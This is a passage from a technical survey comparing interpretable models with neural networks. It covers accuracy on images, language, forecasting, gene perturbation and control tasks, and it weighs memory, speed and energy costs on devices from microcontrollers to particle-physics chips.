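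Julien Ferry, Gabriel Laberge and Ulrich Aïvodji (2023) extended an exact search for rule lists to hybrid models, in which rules answer some cases and a complex model answers the rest. The user sets the minimum share of cases that the rules answer, and the search is guaranteed to find a permitted list with the best possible score on the training data. If the complex model is trained first, the algorithm can choose rules that take its mistakes into account. Training the rules first lets the complex model specialize in the cases they don't answer. The hybrids performed about as well as the complex model alone and occasionally better. A hybrid can do better because a short rule can be more reliable than the complex model where the complex model has fitted noise.

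A hybrid only partly replaces the network. The organisation still has to run, monitor and update it, and people whose cases go to it still get no readable reason for the decision. If the simple model works best for the largest group of customers, members of smaller groups will be sent to the network more often, so a team should report the share of cases passed on for each group along with the overall accuracy. A lender that ranks applicants also has to calibrate the two models separately, because otherwise a 20% risk from the scorecard may not mean the same as a 20% risk from the network.

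Before accepting these complications, a team can look at the cases where the network does better. If most of them share a recognizable feature, such as irregular income, adding a column or a pairwise interaction term may let the simple model handle them without the network.

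## Accuracy cost on images, language, time series and control

All the data sets in the last section had columns that already meant something, but individual pixels mean little, so a network has to compute useful features from them before it can classify a photo. A short tree or a scorecard can't do that, so developers who want a readable image model usually keep most of the network and make only its last stage readable. Forecasting, gene experiments and simple control tasks are closer to tabular data because their inputs are measured quantities. Simple models have beaten networks in all three areas, though some of those networks were weak.

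### Why pixels and words are harder than columns

If a cat in a photo moves ten pixels to the left, many pixels change but the picture still shows a cat. A decision tree that splits on the brightness of one pixel may classify the two photos differently. A linear model has one weight per pixel for each class, so it effectively compares the photo with one blurry template per class. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, a linear model classifies about 40% of photos correctly, compared with more than 99% for the best networks.

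Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, but swapping pixels or words destroys the arrangement that gives them meaning. A decision tree also tests only one feature at a time. An edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels, so a tree needs many tests to detect even one edge in one place.

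A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position, so it can detect an edge anywhere in the image. Later layers combine edges into textures and textures into parts of objects. The last layer is often a weighted sum of these learned features, which people could interpret if they knew what the features meant. Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks are two ways of giving the features a meaning.

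### Prototype networks

Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and others, including Rudin, introduced ProtoPNet in 2019. It classifies a photo by comparing parts of it with parts of training photos:

1. A standard network without its final layers converts the photo into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds 128 numbers that describe one region.
2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with its stored prototypes, ten per class, which are also lists of 128 numbers.
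3. For each prototype, it finds the closest cell, at a squared distance of $d^2$, and computes a similarity score of $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A close match gets a high score and a poor match gets a score near zero.
4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each class.

During training, the algorithm periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training photo of the same class, so the developer can display every prototype as a picture. For a photo of a sparrow, the output might show that its head matches one stored sparrow's head, that its wing matches another's, and how many points each match adds.

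Chen's team tested ProtoPNet on photos of 200 bird species, building it on several standard networks.

| Underlying network | Accuracy of the plain network | Accuracy with prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

The prototypes raised the accuracy of the weakest network and lowered that of the strongest ones by 2 to 3.5 points. Jiaqi Wang and others (2021) later reported that a revised design, TesNet, was more accurate than the plain version of every network they tried on the same bird images.

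A reader can check the sum but not how the patches were matched, because two patches count as similar when their 128 numbers are close, and a network with millions of weights computes those numbers. Adrian Hoffmann and others (2021) found that ordinary JPEG compression, which people barely notice, could change the similarity scores considerably.

Prototypes also save no computation. Comparing a photo with 2,000 prototypes takes about 12.5 million multiplications, on top of the roughly 3.6 billion for ResNet-34.

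### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and others introduced in 2020, forces the network to name what it has detected before it classifies anything:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y$$

The network $\phi$ turns the photo $x$ into a list of scores $c$ for concepts such as "red wing" or "hooked beak". A second function $\psi$, often a weighted sum, uses only these scores to predict the class $y$. Training needs labels for both the concepts and the classes, because one part of the loss compares $c$ with the concept labels and the other compares $y$ with the true class.

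Koh's team used 112 concepts for the same 200 bird species. Training the two stages one after the other gave 75.7% accuracy, training them together gave 80.1%, and an ordinary network reached 82.5%. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck model graded arthritis from ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and its typical error was slightly lower than the ordinary network's (0.418 against 0.440). Doctors grade arthritis from much the same signs, so the concepts contain nearly everything the grade depends on.

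Training both stages together improves accuracy but may make the concept scores harder to read. Anita Mahinpei and others (2021) showed that these scores can carry extra information. For example, a score of 0.73 instead of 0.71 for "red wing" might give the second stage information about the bird's habitat that a person couldn't see from the score.

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so Tuomas Oikarinen and others (2023) used a network trained on captioned images to score them automatically. This let them build a concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The model was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network it was built on.

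### AsymMirai and breast cancer risk

Mirai is a network that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from four mammograms, two of each breast. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) replaced the network's second half with a calculation that doctors can follow. They began by giving Mirai examinations in which one breast was a mirror image of the other. Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images contained lesions that needed attention, so it seemed to depend on differences between the left and right breasts.

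Both models pass each image through the same kind of 18-layer network. Mirai then sends the features to a transformer, the type of network used in language models. AsymMirai instead measures how much the features of the left and right breasts differ at each location. It finds the area with the largest difference in each of the two views and averages the two differences. The software can draw these areas on the mammogram.

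| Risk period | AsymMirai, AUROC | Mirai, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

All three differences are statistically significant, although the abstract calls the results similar. AsymMirai keeps 85% of Mirai's AUROC gain over chance (0.5) at one year and 76% at five years. Both figures are below the 90% standard that Pigot and colleagues set for their transplant models.

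The article also reports a three-year AUROC of 0.92 for 183 patients in whom AsymMirai highlighted the same tissue at successive screenings. These patients are a selected group, so the figure isn't comparable with Mirai's 0.72 for all patients.

The area *AsymMirai* highlights is still useful because it lets a radiologist discount the score in some false alarms, where the "difference" was an implant missing from one image or a badly positioned breast. Mirai also gave high scores to two of the three women in these examples, without indicating why.

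### Does interpretable vision cost nothing?

Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that many techniques make vision networks much more interpretable without sacrificing accuracy, even on the most challenging benchmarks, and cited ProtoPNet and concept bottlenecks as examples. But in the original tests of both methods on birds, the interpretable version was usually less accurate, typically by two to three points against a good network. The loss was about four points on ImageNet, and AsymMirai, from Rudin's own group, lost up to 0.05 AUROC. The results for TesNet and the knee X-rays support the claim better, and suggest that careful design can sometimes avoid the loss.

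All of these are still deep networks, though, so the claim covers only what Rudin and colleagues call partially interpretable models. Nobody has shown that a model a person can read in full comes close to the accuracy of a good network on ordinary photos. The argument from label noise gives no reason to expect it, since Rudin treats vision as free of noise.

### Classifying text

A word, unlike a pixel, has meaning by itself, so simple models can do nearly as well as large networks on some language tasks. In 2012, Sida Wang and Christopher Manning classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative with 91.2% accuracy, using a linear model based only on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. In 2019, Chi Sun and others reached 95.8% with BERT, a network with 340 million weights.

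The accuracy gap is wider for single sentences than for long reviews. On a benchmark of sentences from film reviews, Richard Socher and others (2013) reported 83.1% accuracy for a model that counted words and word pairs, and BERT later reached 94.9%. Misreading a few of the dozens of clues in a long review rarely matters, but the sentiment of a single sentence may depend entirely on a phrase like "hardly a triumph". Aug-imodels, which take their word scores from a language model during training, can recover part of the lost accuracy.

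These linear models may store hundreds of thousands of weights, but each prediction involves only the phrases in the text being classified, which a person can check. They are a realistic option for sorting messages by topic or filtering spam. For harder tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that linear and additive models were not expressive enough.

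### Generating text

No known compact, readable model matches a large language model at generating text. A classifier picks one of a few labels, whereas a text generator picks the next word or word fragment from tens of thousands, hundreds of times in a row, while taking account of everything written so far. A short model that does this as well may be impossible, because much of a language model's output depends on a huge number of separate facts that no short rule can contain.

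The most transparent alternative to a large language model is a table of which words have followed which. Jiacheng Liu and others (2024) built one called Infini-gram from trillions of words. To predict what comes next, it finds the longest run of preceding words that also appears in its source documents. It predicted the next word or word fragment correctly 47% of the time, and a user can trace each prediction to those documents. But the table takes up terabytes and can't follow instructions.

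#### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried to make the language model itself easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code, keeping the largest weights in each part of the model after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each unit had only a few connections.

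The team then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records which kind it was. A later step finds the position of the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The team also found that a model closes nested lists by averaging the number of opening brackets over the text. They therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The prediction was right, and very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models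 of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. They also couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The three circuits they explained by hand were among the simplest and took about a day of work each, and nobody has yet explained a whole model this way.

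#### Language models in 2026

Follow-up work has made more of these models readable without making them much larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain many of the remaining weights individually, far more often than in ordinary models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the active units instead of the weights. Their model writes short children's stories, and in each layer only eight of the 8,192 units in the main processing block can be active at once.

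A second language model tested whether the units made sense by describing what activated each one and then using the description to pick out new examples. It succeeded 87% of the time for the sparse model's units and 61% for those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well (guessing gives 50%). For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 units reproduced the prediction, and the median was 12 units. But the sparse layers had to be eight times wider than the ordinary model's. In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described weight-sparse training as much more expensive than normal training and hard to scale.

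*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs, describes the largest attempt so far, Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model with eight billion weights. Just before the model chooses a word, a readable stage splits the word's score into contributions from over 33,000 labelled concepts and an unlabelled remainder. On average, the model came within about 10% of the benchmark scores of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. That comparison mixes the effect of the bottleneck with the effect of less training. In more controlled tests at smaller scales, the company found a small loss in performance that did not grow as the models got larger.

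This is a good result for partly readable models. But as in the bird example, an unreadable network computes the concept scores, and some of the information bypasses the labels.

### Forecasting time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a city's hourly electricity use. Forecasters have long used short formulas such as ARIMA, which predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and forecasting errors, and exponential smoothing, which averages past values, giving recent ones more weight. From about 2019, researchers published increasingly elaborate transformers for long forecasts.

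Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five of them with linear models. One of these, DLinear, uses a moving average to split the past values into a smooth trend and a remainder, then forecasts each with a table of weights and adds the results:

$$\hat{X} = W_{\text{trend}}\,X_{\text{trend}} + W_{\text{rest}}\,X_{\text{rest}}$$

Forecasting 96 hours from the previous 336 takes 32,256 weights in each table. That is too many to read as a list, but a heat map of each table can show, for example, that the forecast depends mostly on the same hour of earlier days. The results below are mean squared errors on scaled data, where lower is better. FEDformer was the strongest transformer overall.

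| Data and length of forecast | DLinear | FEDformer | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, 96 hours | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic, 96 hours | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather, 16 hours | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates, 96 days | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
| Flu-like illness, 24 weeks | 2.215 | 3.228 | 6.587 |

The exchange-rate results show how weak the transformers were. Forecasting by repeating the last known value, which requires no training, produced just over half of FEDformer's error.

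Newer networks soon had lower errors than DLinear. PatchTST, a transformer that Yuqi Nie and others published in 2023, had errors of 0.129 on the electricity data, 0.360 on traffic and 0.149 on weather. *XLinear* (2026) reports that DLinear's squared error is about 23.5% higher than a newer lightweight network's.

However, linear models have also improved. According to *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026), FITS, a model with a single linear layer that works on the frequencies in the data, matches PatchTST with only 10,000 to 50,000 weights. This is more impressive than DLinear's result because PatchTST was a strong network. *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025) reports that linear models did far better than transformers on a temperature-forecasting task, but those transformers were from the same generation that DLinear had already beaten.

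#### Foundation models against classical formulas

The strongest networks for time series are now foundation models pretrained on many series. *t0* (2026) lists Chronos-2's error on GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, as 30% lower than that of the seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides short forecasts from the same benchmark into eight groups. Google's TimesFM 3.0 had 50% to 70% of the seasonal naive method's error, while a straight trend line did worse than the seasonal naive method in every group.

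Neither comparison uses a good classical formula. Public benchmarks also overlap heavily with training data. Of 401 data sets used to test such models, only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. To avoid this overlap, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (*Foundation or Formula?*, 2026) generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes. They then compared 12-step forecasts from TimesFM-3, which has 330 million weights, with those from automatically fitted classical methods.

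Neither TimesFM-3 nor the classical methods won overall. For any given process and series length, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one case. The classical methods did worst on series with only two seasonal cycles, which are too few to estimate a seasonal pattern. With at least four cycles, ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process. Those data suit ARIMA by design, but the two approaches showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy on 101 real economic series recorded after TimesFM-3's documented training data ended.

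For a business with several years of monthly sales, a short formula can therefore match one of the best networks available. With little history or an unfamiliar pattern, the network is the safer choice, at least for forecasts of the near future.

### Aftershocks and the two-parameter model

In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and others trained a network to predict where aftershocks will occur after a large earthquake. It had six layers of 50 units, with 13,451 weights, and used 12 inputs computed from the change in stress underground. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the traditional stress formula.

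Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, got the same 0.85 from a logistic regression with one input, the sum of the absolute stress values, and two fitted numbers. They then replaced the stress estimates with two quantities that are easier to measure: the distance $r$ from the fault rupture and the average slip $d$ along it, both in metres. This raised the AUROC to 0.86:

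$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10.18 \,-\, 2.32 \log_{10} r \,+\, 1.16 \log_{10} d)}}$$

For an average slip of one metre, the formula gives a score of 0.71 at a distance of 10 km and 0.19 at 100 km. These scores are useful for ranking places but aren't probabilities. Only 5.4% of the places that the formula scored above 0.5 had aftershocks, and the percentage was the same for the network.

The network had looked impressive because it was compared with a poor baseline. Many of the same researchers had already reported an AUROC of about 0.85 for simple stress measures in 2017, and the 2018 article noted that such measures explained most of the network's output. The network was trained well enough to reach about the best score anyone got from those inputs, but they offered little to learn beyond the fact that aftershocks cluster near the rupture. A network might learn more from more detailed seismic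 records.

### Predicting the effects of altered genes

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Testing all pairs of 20,000 genes would take about 200 million experiments, so a model that could predict the results would be valuable. Several groups have trained foundation models on millions of cells partly for this purpose.

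Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. In the first test, the networks trained on the effects of 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then predicted the effects of 62 new pairs. The simple model just added the two single effects:

$$\hat{y} = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

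Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the gene activities measured after altering each gene alone, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the activity in untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If altering gene A raises a reading by 1.0 and altering gene B lowers it by 0.3, the model predicts that altering both will raise it by 0.7. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this model, even though it used no data on pairs.

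By definition, addition can't predict interactions, where altering two genes together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. None of the networks found interactions better than a model that predicted no change from untreated cells. In a further test on single genes whose alteration was not in the training data, no network consistently beat a linear model or even the average of the training results.

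These networks were weak at the task. Three of them made the same prediction for most genes, whichever gene the experimenters had altered. The team asked the networks' developers to check the test code, which makes a simple mistake in running them less likely. But the team used only four data sets, all from laboratory cell lines, and three of those data sets came from cancer cells.

#### Replies and later tests

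*Systema* also found that simple averages performed about as well as three established networks on ten data sets. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* argues that such results show only that size and pretraining haven't been enough for these tasks, not that deep models can't work.

The main dispute now is how to score the predictions. According to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, foundation models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks, and the question remains open. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports a new network, PerturbedVAE, that beats the simple baselines on pairs of genes. Part of its advantage comes from reproducing differences between individual cells, which a sum of averages isn't designed to do. That part may not matter to a biologist who needs only the average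 effect.

The reverse task is to identify the altered gene from its effects. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) notes that established models for predicting effects perform close to chance at this on new cell lines. A drug developer looking for a gene to target needs this kind of answer, so a model that only predicts effects well is not enough.

### Control policies

A controller's score is its return, the total reward it collects. Many standard control tasks supply a few measured quantities, such as a position and a speed, which suit trees and formulas. Trees trained with VIPER to imitate a teacher network balanced a pole for as long as the test allowed and won the video game Pong 21–0. Both scores are the highest possible, so a weak teacher can't explain them. But the Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles instead of pixels, and it had hundreds of nodes.

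Hector Kohler and others made a broader comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). They converted trained networks into linear rules, trees and other small programs for classic control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. Some of the more readable controllers earned higher returns than less readable ones. No form was best on every task, so a developer has to try several.

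Formulas have also done well when the search optimizes the return directly. Mikel Landajuela and others (2021) searched for short formulas on eight control tasks and reported that the formulas ranked better on average than seven standard deep-learning algorithms. Unlike VIPER, such a search doesn't have to copy a network's strategy.

Small trees fail on some tasks that look easy. Sascha Marton and others used a method called SYMPOL to train trees directly by reinforcement learning. The trees matched a network at balancing a pole and nearly matched it at driving a car up a hill. In a simulated moon landing with only eight inputs, their average return was below zero, while the network exceeded the 200 points that normally count as success. Landing requires smooth adjustments to several quantities at once, but a small tree can respond only in steps.

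Abhinav Verma and others (2018) found a different trade-off in a car-racing simulator. Their short program took about 62 seconds per lap on one track, compared with about 54 for the network, but the program completed new tracks on which the network crashed. A small loss in performance may be acceptable if the controller has to work under new conditions.

Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht (2018) found that linear controllers could make simulated robots walk as well as the neural networks of the time did. A linear controller is a simple calculation, but it can still be too long to read, since one for a humanoid robot with 376 inputs and 17 motors has 6,392 weights. A robot that works from camera images also still needs a network to locate the objects around it before a tree or formula can choose an action.

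## Memory, speed and energy

A simple model can need a thousandth of the memory of the network it replaces, or less. Whether it also saves time, money or battery life depends on the rest of the system. For example, if a robot needs a network to process its camera images, replacing only the controller with a short formula saves little, because the image network does nearly all the computation. Developers can calculate memory and operation counts without running the model, but they have to measure time and energy, which also depend on the hardware and software.

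### Counting memory and operations

To find how much memory a model takes up, count the numbers it stores and multiply by the bytes each one needs. A full tree of depth four has 15 questions and 16 leaves. If each question takes one byte to identify its feature and four for its threshold, and each leaf takes two bytes for its risk, the tree needs

$$15 \times (1 + 4) + 16 \times 2 = 107 \text{ bytes}$$

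An EBM with 30 features and 256 bins per feature stores 7,680 values, which take up about 31 KB at four bytes each. The boundaries between the bins can take up about another 31 KB. A pair term with 32 bins for each of its two features adds 4 KB.

A small network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output has one weight per connection and one constant per unit:

$$(30 \times 256 + 256) + (256 \times 256 + 256) + (256 + 1) = 73{,}985$$

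At four bytes each, these parameters take 296 KB. The foundation model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) has about 53 million parameters for classification, which take 213 MB. Its successor, in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), has 220 million, which take 880 MB.

| Model | Memory | Main work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 16 leaves | About 100 bytes | 4 comparisons |
| EBM, 30 features, no pair terms | 31 KB, plus bin boundaries | 30 lookups and 30 additions |
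| Network with 73,985 parameters | 296 KB | 73,472 multiplications and about as many additions |
| TabPFN-3 classifier | 213 MB, plus the training table | Depends on the size of the training table |

A multiplication takes more work than a comparison, so it is fairer to count the logic-gate operations each one needs on a chip. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (Yue and Jha, 2024) gives figures for 16-bit numbers of about 137 gate operations for a comparison in a tree and about 600 for an average operation in a network. At those rates, the tree in the table needs about 550 gate operations per prediction and the small network about 90 million.

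Yue and Jha applied the method to 20 tabular data sets. They also tested logic networks, the models that Suh and Jha later tried to improve by distillation. An ordinary network needed 2 million gate operations to predict which customers would leave a phone company, while a logic network needed 1,300 and a tree 503. The logic network and the tree were also more accurate. The ordinary network was much more accurate at recognizing the 26 letters of the alphabet, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7% using 9.6 million gate operations. The logic network reached 69.1% with 22,400 operations, and the tree 39.7% with about 1,000.

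These counts leave out the time a device spends fetching data and starting the software, so measured gains can be much smaller. *Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices* (2026) reports about 0.2 ms per prediction for logic networks on brain-wave recordings. An ordinary network with 500,000 parameters took 0.63 ms, only about three times as long.

Software can affect measured speed as much as the model does. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) found that logic networks ran faster than ordinary networks on a standard processor. However, the logic networks ran as compiled C code, while the ordinary networks ran in PyTorch, a general-purpose package with more overhead. Part of the measured advantage may therefore come from the code.

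### Why a tabular foundation model slows down as its table grows

A tabular foundation model processes its training table with attention, an operation that compares each row with every other row. For $r$ rows and $c$ columns (up to 500), *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gives the cost as growing in proportion to

$$r^2c + rc^2$$

For a table with 20 columns, increasing the number of rows from 1,000 to 10,000 makes the computation about 98 times larger. TabPFN-3 first compresses each row into a single list of numbers, so the number of columns no longer multiplies the $r^2$ term. The computation for a large table still roughly quadruples when the number of rows doubles.

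A user who needs many predictions from the same table can save the intermediate results in a cache. The model then compares each new row only with the stored training rows, so the extra work per prediction grows in proportion to $r$ instead of $r^2$. Prior Labs reports that building the cache for a million rows takes about 107 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The cache takes up 7 GiB. By default, TabPFN-3 averages eight versions of its prediction, each with its own cache. Once its cache is built, one version takes 0.1 to 3 ms per row in batches of 100 rows.

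Single predictions are less efficient, because the processor must move the weights and the cache through memory for just one row. *Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026) timed single predictions on ten data sets with between 666 and 68,012 training rows. TabPFN-3 took a median of 243 to 3,308 ms on a graphics processor, depending on how it used the cache. An ensemble of boosted trees took 4.4 ms on an ordinary processor and ranked slightly higher for accuracy on the BeyondArena benchmark. A team that needs only speed can therefore switch to boosted trees, although they are no easier to interpret.

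### From 53 million weights to 8,546

Distillation can also make a foundation model small and fast without making it readable. Dey and Kumar (2026), in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, trained a small network on TabPFN's outputs. They called the task loan approval, but the real outcome was whether a person in American census data earned more than $50,000. The student has 99 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and two outputs:

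$$(99 \times 64 + 64) + (64 \times 32 + 32) + (32 \times 2 + 2) = 8{,}546$$

The student model has 6,220 times fewer parameters than its teacher and takes up about 34 KB. Its accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 85.0% for TabPFN, and its AUROC was 0.9125, compared with 0.9175. The timings below are for a pipeline that also includes a second student of similar size, which predicts a loan amount.

| Hardware | TabPFN | Small networks |
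|---|---|---|
| Shared computer, ordinary processor | 12,578 ms | 5.67 ms |
| Shared computer, graphics processor | 838.6 ms | 0.38 ms |
| Apple M5 Pro, ordinary processor | 19,579 ms | 6.09 ms |

The small networks were at least 2,200 times faster than the teacher, which seems to have run without a cache. A cache would probably narrow the gap.

The student stores about as many numbers as the EBM in the earlier table, but a reader can interpret only the EBM's. This makes problems in the student harder to trace. Dey and Kumar found that the largest gap in error rates between racial groups rose from 0.431 for the teacher to 0.490 for the student. In an EBM, a reviewer could start by checking which curves raise or lower the affected group's scores, but the student's 8,546 weights provide no similar starting point.

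The prediction was one step in an assistant that answers questions such as "what if this customer had a master's degree?". One language model interprets the question and another writes the answer. On the graphics processor, average response time fell from 5.86 to 1.53 seconds. The language models take up nearly all of the remaining time, so replacing the student with a scorecard would save less than a millisecond.

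### Microcontrollers and sensors

A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on a single chip, often with only a few kilobytes of working memory. In 2017, Ashish Kumar, Saurabh Goyal and Manik Varma introduced Bonsai, a tree-based model that could run on an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist board with 2 KB of working memory and 32 KB of program storage. Bonsai compresses the inputs into a few weighted sums, then uses a shallow tree whose nodes all contribute to the prediction. The weighted sums keep the tree small but make it much harder to read than a tree that tests one feature at a time.

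Readable models can also run on such devices if converted into efficient code. In *Efficient hardware implementation of interpretable machine learning*, Schauer, Goodarzi and colleagues (2025) rewrote models for industrial sensor data as neural-network layers, which most hardware runs efficiently. The models compute summaries of a signal, such as the average and slope of each segment, select the most useful ones and combine them with a simple statistical rule. The layers perform the same calculations, so each step keeps its meaning.

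For a model that checks a hydraulic valve, the average runtime on a small board fell from 158.8 ms in ordinary Python to 1.12 ms, with no change in accuracy. Storing each number in one byte instead of four reduced the runtime to 0.36 ms and memory use to about a quarter. This lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.4%, but accuracy in detecting damage in carbon-fibre plates fell from 96.6% to 88.1%. Schauer and colleagues attribute such losses partly to using one scale for features of very different sizes, which leaves too little precision for the small ones.

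Processing data on the sensor can save energy because the device no longer has to transmit the raw signal, and transmission often uses more energy than anything else the device does. A small uninterpretable network running on the sensor would also avoid this transmission.

### Programmable chips in particle physics

The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces far more data than its experiments can store. Electronics near the detectors must therefore decide within about a microsecond whether to keep each collision. Many of these systems use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular calculation. *da4ml* (2025) notes that a network in such a system must also produce a new prediction every 25 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

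Tsoi, Pol and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Regression on FPGAs for Fast Machine Learning Inference*, used PySR to find formulas for this kind of chip. The task was to identify which of five kinds of particle had produced a jet, a narrow spray of other particles. Each kind has its own formula, and the highest score wins. One of the shorter formulas, for the W boson, is

$$-0.31\,\bigl(m + (2.09 - m)\sin(8.02\,c + 0.98)\bigr) - 0.5$$

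where $m$ is the rescaled number of particles in the jet and $c$ measures how its energy is spread out. A physicist can read this formula, although the sine term may not correspond to anything physical.

The fastest formulas took an estimated 5 nanoseconds, compared with 65 for a network with three hidden layers. The network was right about 75% of the time, and the formulas kept more than 90% of that accuracy, so they lost less than about 7.5 percentage points. The network was also larger than it had to be. *SymbolNet* (2024) points out that Tsoi and colleagues stored its weights with fewer digits but did not delete any, and sets up a comparison with networks compressed in both ways.

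Such compressed networks can be very fast. *Leveraging Industrial Foundation Models at the Edge of Particle Physics Detectors* (2026) estimates that two networks would each run in 25 nanoseconds after many of their weights were deleted and the rest were stored with fewer digits. Boosted trees also suit these chips. In *FQTree*, Que, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave each tree only as many digits as its contribution required, and the resulting designs used 26% to 57% fewer of the chip's basic logic blocks than earlier boosted-tree designs.

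### Measured energy

The energy a prediction uses is the device's average power multiplied by the time it takes. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) measured the energy several models used to classify the same test set of texts. The table shows each model's total for the whole set.

| Model | Energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on word counts | Under 0.01 Wh | 43% |
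| Linear model on embeddings | 0.12 Wh | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights | 5.86 Wh | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights | 48.60 Wh | 48% |

The most accurate model used about 400 times less energy than the largest language model. But it relied on embeddings, which come from a neural network, so a person can't follow the whole calculation. The word-count model is readable and used even less energy, but its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower.

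A method that draws less power can still use more energy if it runs longer. *TS2TabPFN* (2026) compared a TabPFN-based method for classifying time series with HC2, which ran entirely on an ordinary processor. HC2 drew about 35 watts, while the TabPFN method drew up to 103. On one data set, HC2 still used 102.76 Wh for the whole process, compared with 1.66 Wh for the TabPFN method, which finished much sooner. HC2 isn't a small interpretable model, so the comparison doesn't show whether replacing TabPFN with one would save energy.

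Direct energy measurements for readable models on small devices are harder to find. Schauer and colleagues inferred energy savings from shorter runtimes. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) measured a graphics processor's power use but only estimated the power use of the logic circuit meant to replace a language-model classifier.

### When a simple model saves little

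Compression can remove much of the network's size disadvantage. If a developer deletes 90% of the weights in the 296 KB network and stores the rest in one byte each, the remaining weights take about 7 KB. Recording their positions might add another 15 KB. The total of about 22 KB would be smaller than the 31 KB EBM, though the developer could also store the EBM's values in one byte each. Whether the network stays accurate after losing so many weights depends on the task.

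Preparing the inputs can also take longer than the prediction. Chistyakov and colleagues' boosted trees use additional features that the software computes from the original columns. With the standard software, a single tuned model took 44 to 51 ms per row. Compiling the feature code and skipping features that the trees never used reduced this to 0.8 or 0.9 ms, with identical predictions. The 5 nanoseconds for the particle-jet formulas don't include the time to compute the 16 features that describe each jet.

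Moving data can take most of the time allowed. *Development of Deep Neural Network First-Level Hardware Track Trigger* (2025) describes a network for Belle II, a particle-physics experiment in Japan, that has to finish within 850 nanoseconds. Input and output take 515 nanoseconds. If the system used the full 850 and replacing the network with a formula saved 60, the total would fall by only about 7%.

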